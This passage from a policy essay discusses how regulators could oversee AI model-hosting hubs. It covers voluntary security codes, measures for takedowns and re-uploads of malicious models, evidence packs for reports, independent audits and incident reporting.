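Some governments have preferred voluntary codes to binding duties. In January 2025 the British government published one on the cyber security of AI. Under the code, developers should secure their supply chains and publish hashes so that others can check a model's files, and organisations that adopt a poorly documented model should be able to justify the choice. The code is written mainly for those who build and operate AI systems, so it offers little guidance to sites that only host models.

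Remler proposes that the US Department of Commerce set security-testing practices for cloud providers that run models from untrusted developers. The same practices could cover hubs that run models for visitors, since they do much the same thing.

A code with no penalty will not change the behaviour of a hub that ignores security. It can still affect liability, because a court deciding a negligence case may treat an accepted code as evidence of what a careful company does. A regulator could also begin with a voluntary code, see which precautions work, and write only those into a safe harbour.

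### Audits, incident reports and performance measures

Counts of reports or removals are poor measures of safety. American regulators sent online platforms nearly 90,000 takedown notices about hazardous products in 2025, according to Consumer Reports' *Digital Marketplace Accountability and Safety* (2026). That number could be high because the platforms were dangerous or because inspectors were diligent, and it doesn't measure how quickly the platforms removed the products. Four other measures would be more useful for judging a hub, provided a regulator defines them precisely.

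| Measure | How to count it | How a hub could make itself look better |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads after notice | From receipt of a usable report until the block | Calling good reports incomplete |
| Time to removal | Median and slowest tenth, from receipt of the report | Starting the clock at confirmation |
| Re-upload rate | Share of removed models that return within 30 days, including altered copies | Searching only for exact copies |
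| Wrongful removals | Share of a random sample that outside reviewers would reverse | Counting only successful appeals |

For the five GGUF models, for example, the first figure would be up to 379 downloads, depending on when Hugging Face received a report. The re-upload rate would have exposed a problem in the Qwen2 campaign, where 19 new repositories appeared within days of a takedown.

All four measures could reward a hub for rejecting valid reports, because a model it never removes has no removal time. Auditors should also examine a random sample of rejected reports. The samples can be fairly small. If reviewers checked 400 removals and found 5 per cent were wrong, the true rate would probably be between about 3 and 7 per cent.

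Gorwa and Veale suggest standard "evidence packs" that list what a report must contain for each kind of complaint. For malware, a pack might require the file's hash, the dangerous instruction and a safe way to reproduce what it does. This would help hubs act on claims they cannot easily investigate themselves and make clear when their deadline to act begins. A user who cannot complete the pack should still be able to send a simple report.

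Auditors should be independent of the hub and of the companies that sell it scanners. They should test the scanners with samples the hub has not seen and check whether warnings reached the people who downloaded a malicious model. Yearly audits would suit a large hub like Hugging Face, while a regulator could inspect small hubs only after a serious complaint.

Large hubs should also have to report serious incidents, such as a break-in or a malicious model that reached many users. Delangue's demand that AI companies publish what their agents did is reasonable, but his own company should be equally open. It did not explain in July how it had checked its public models for tampering. An incident report should describe how the hub checked its models and give outside investigators enough data to repeat the check. The hub can withhold details that would help another attacker until it has fixed the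 flaw.

Penalties should depend mainly on a hub's pattern of conduct, because fining hubs for every model they miss would push them to block too much. A regulator should act when a hub repeatedly leaves credible reports unread, hides its error rates or keeps promoting accounts it has reason to distrust.
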